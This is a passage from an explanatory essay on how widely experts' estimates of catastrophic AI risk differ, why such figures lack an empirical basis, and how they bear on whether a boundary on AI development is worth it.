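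Estimates by prominent individuals are even further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% from Yampolskiy, more than 80% from Hendrycks, 20% from the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Amodei, and notes that some estimates are close to zero. Many of these people didn't specify a time period, and they didn't all mean the same thing. Amodei, for example, was talking about something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025), which could include disasters that most people survive.

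None of these numbers is based on a record of similar events. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire because thousands of houses burn down every year, but nobody has built a superintelligence. Researchers know a lot about how AI systems work, but that doesn't make them good at predicting how governments, companies and future machines will behave. The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. At the public event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate beforehand was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median. However, the audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, and they answered a slightly different question more than two years after the researchers did.

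Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that speculation about such risks distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. This is a reasonable concern about priorities, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Poor evidence doesn't justify estimating the risk at 0% any more than at 50%.

The survey questions also concern the total risk from AI, while the break-even condition depends on how much of that risk a particular boundary would remove. Of two researchers who both answer 5%, one might fear losing control of AGI and expect a no-AGI boundary to remove nearly all of the risk, while the other might fear engineered viruses and expect even a narrow-only boundary to remove very little.
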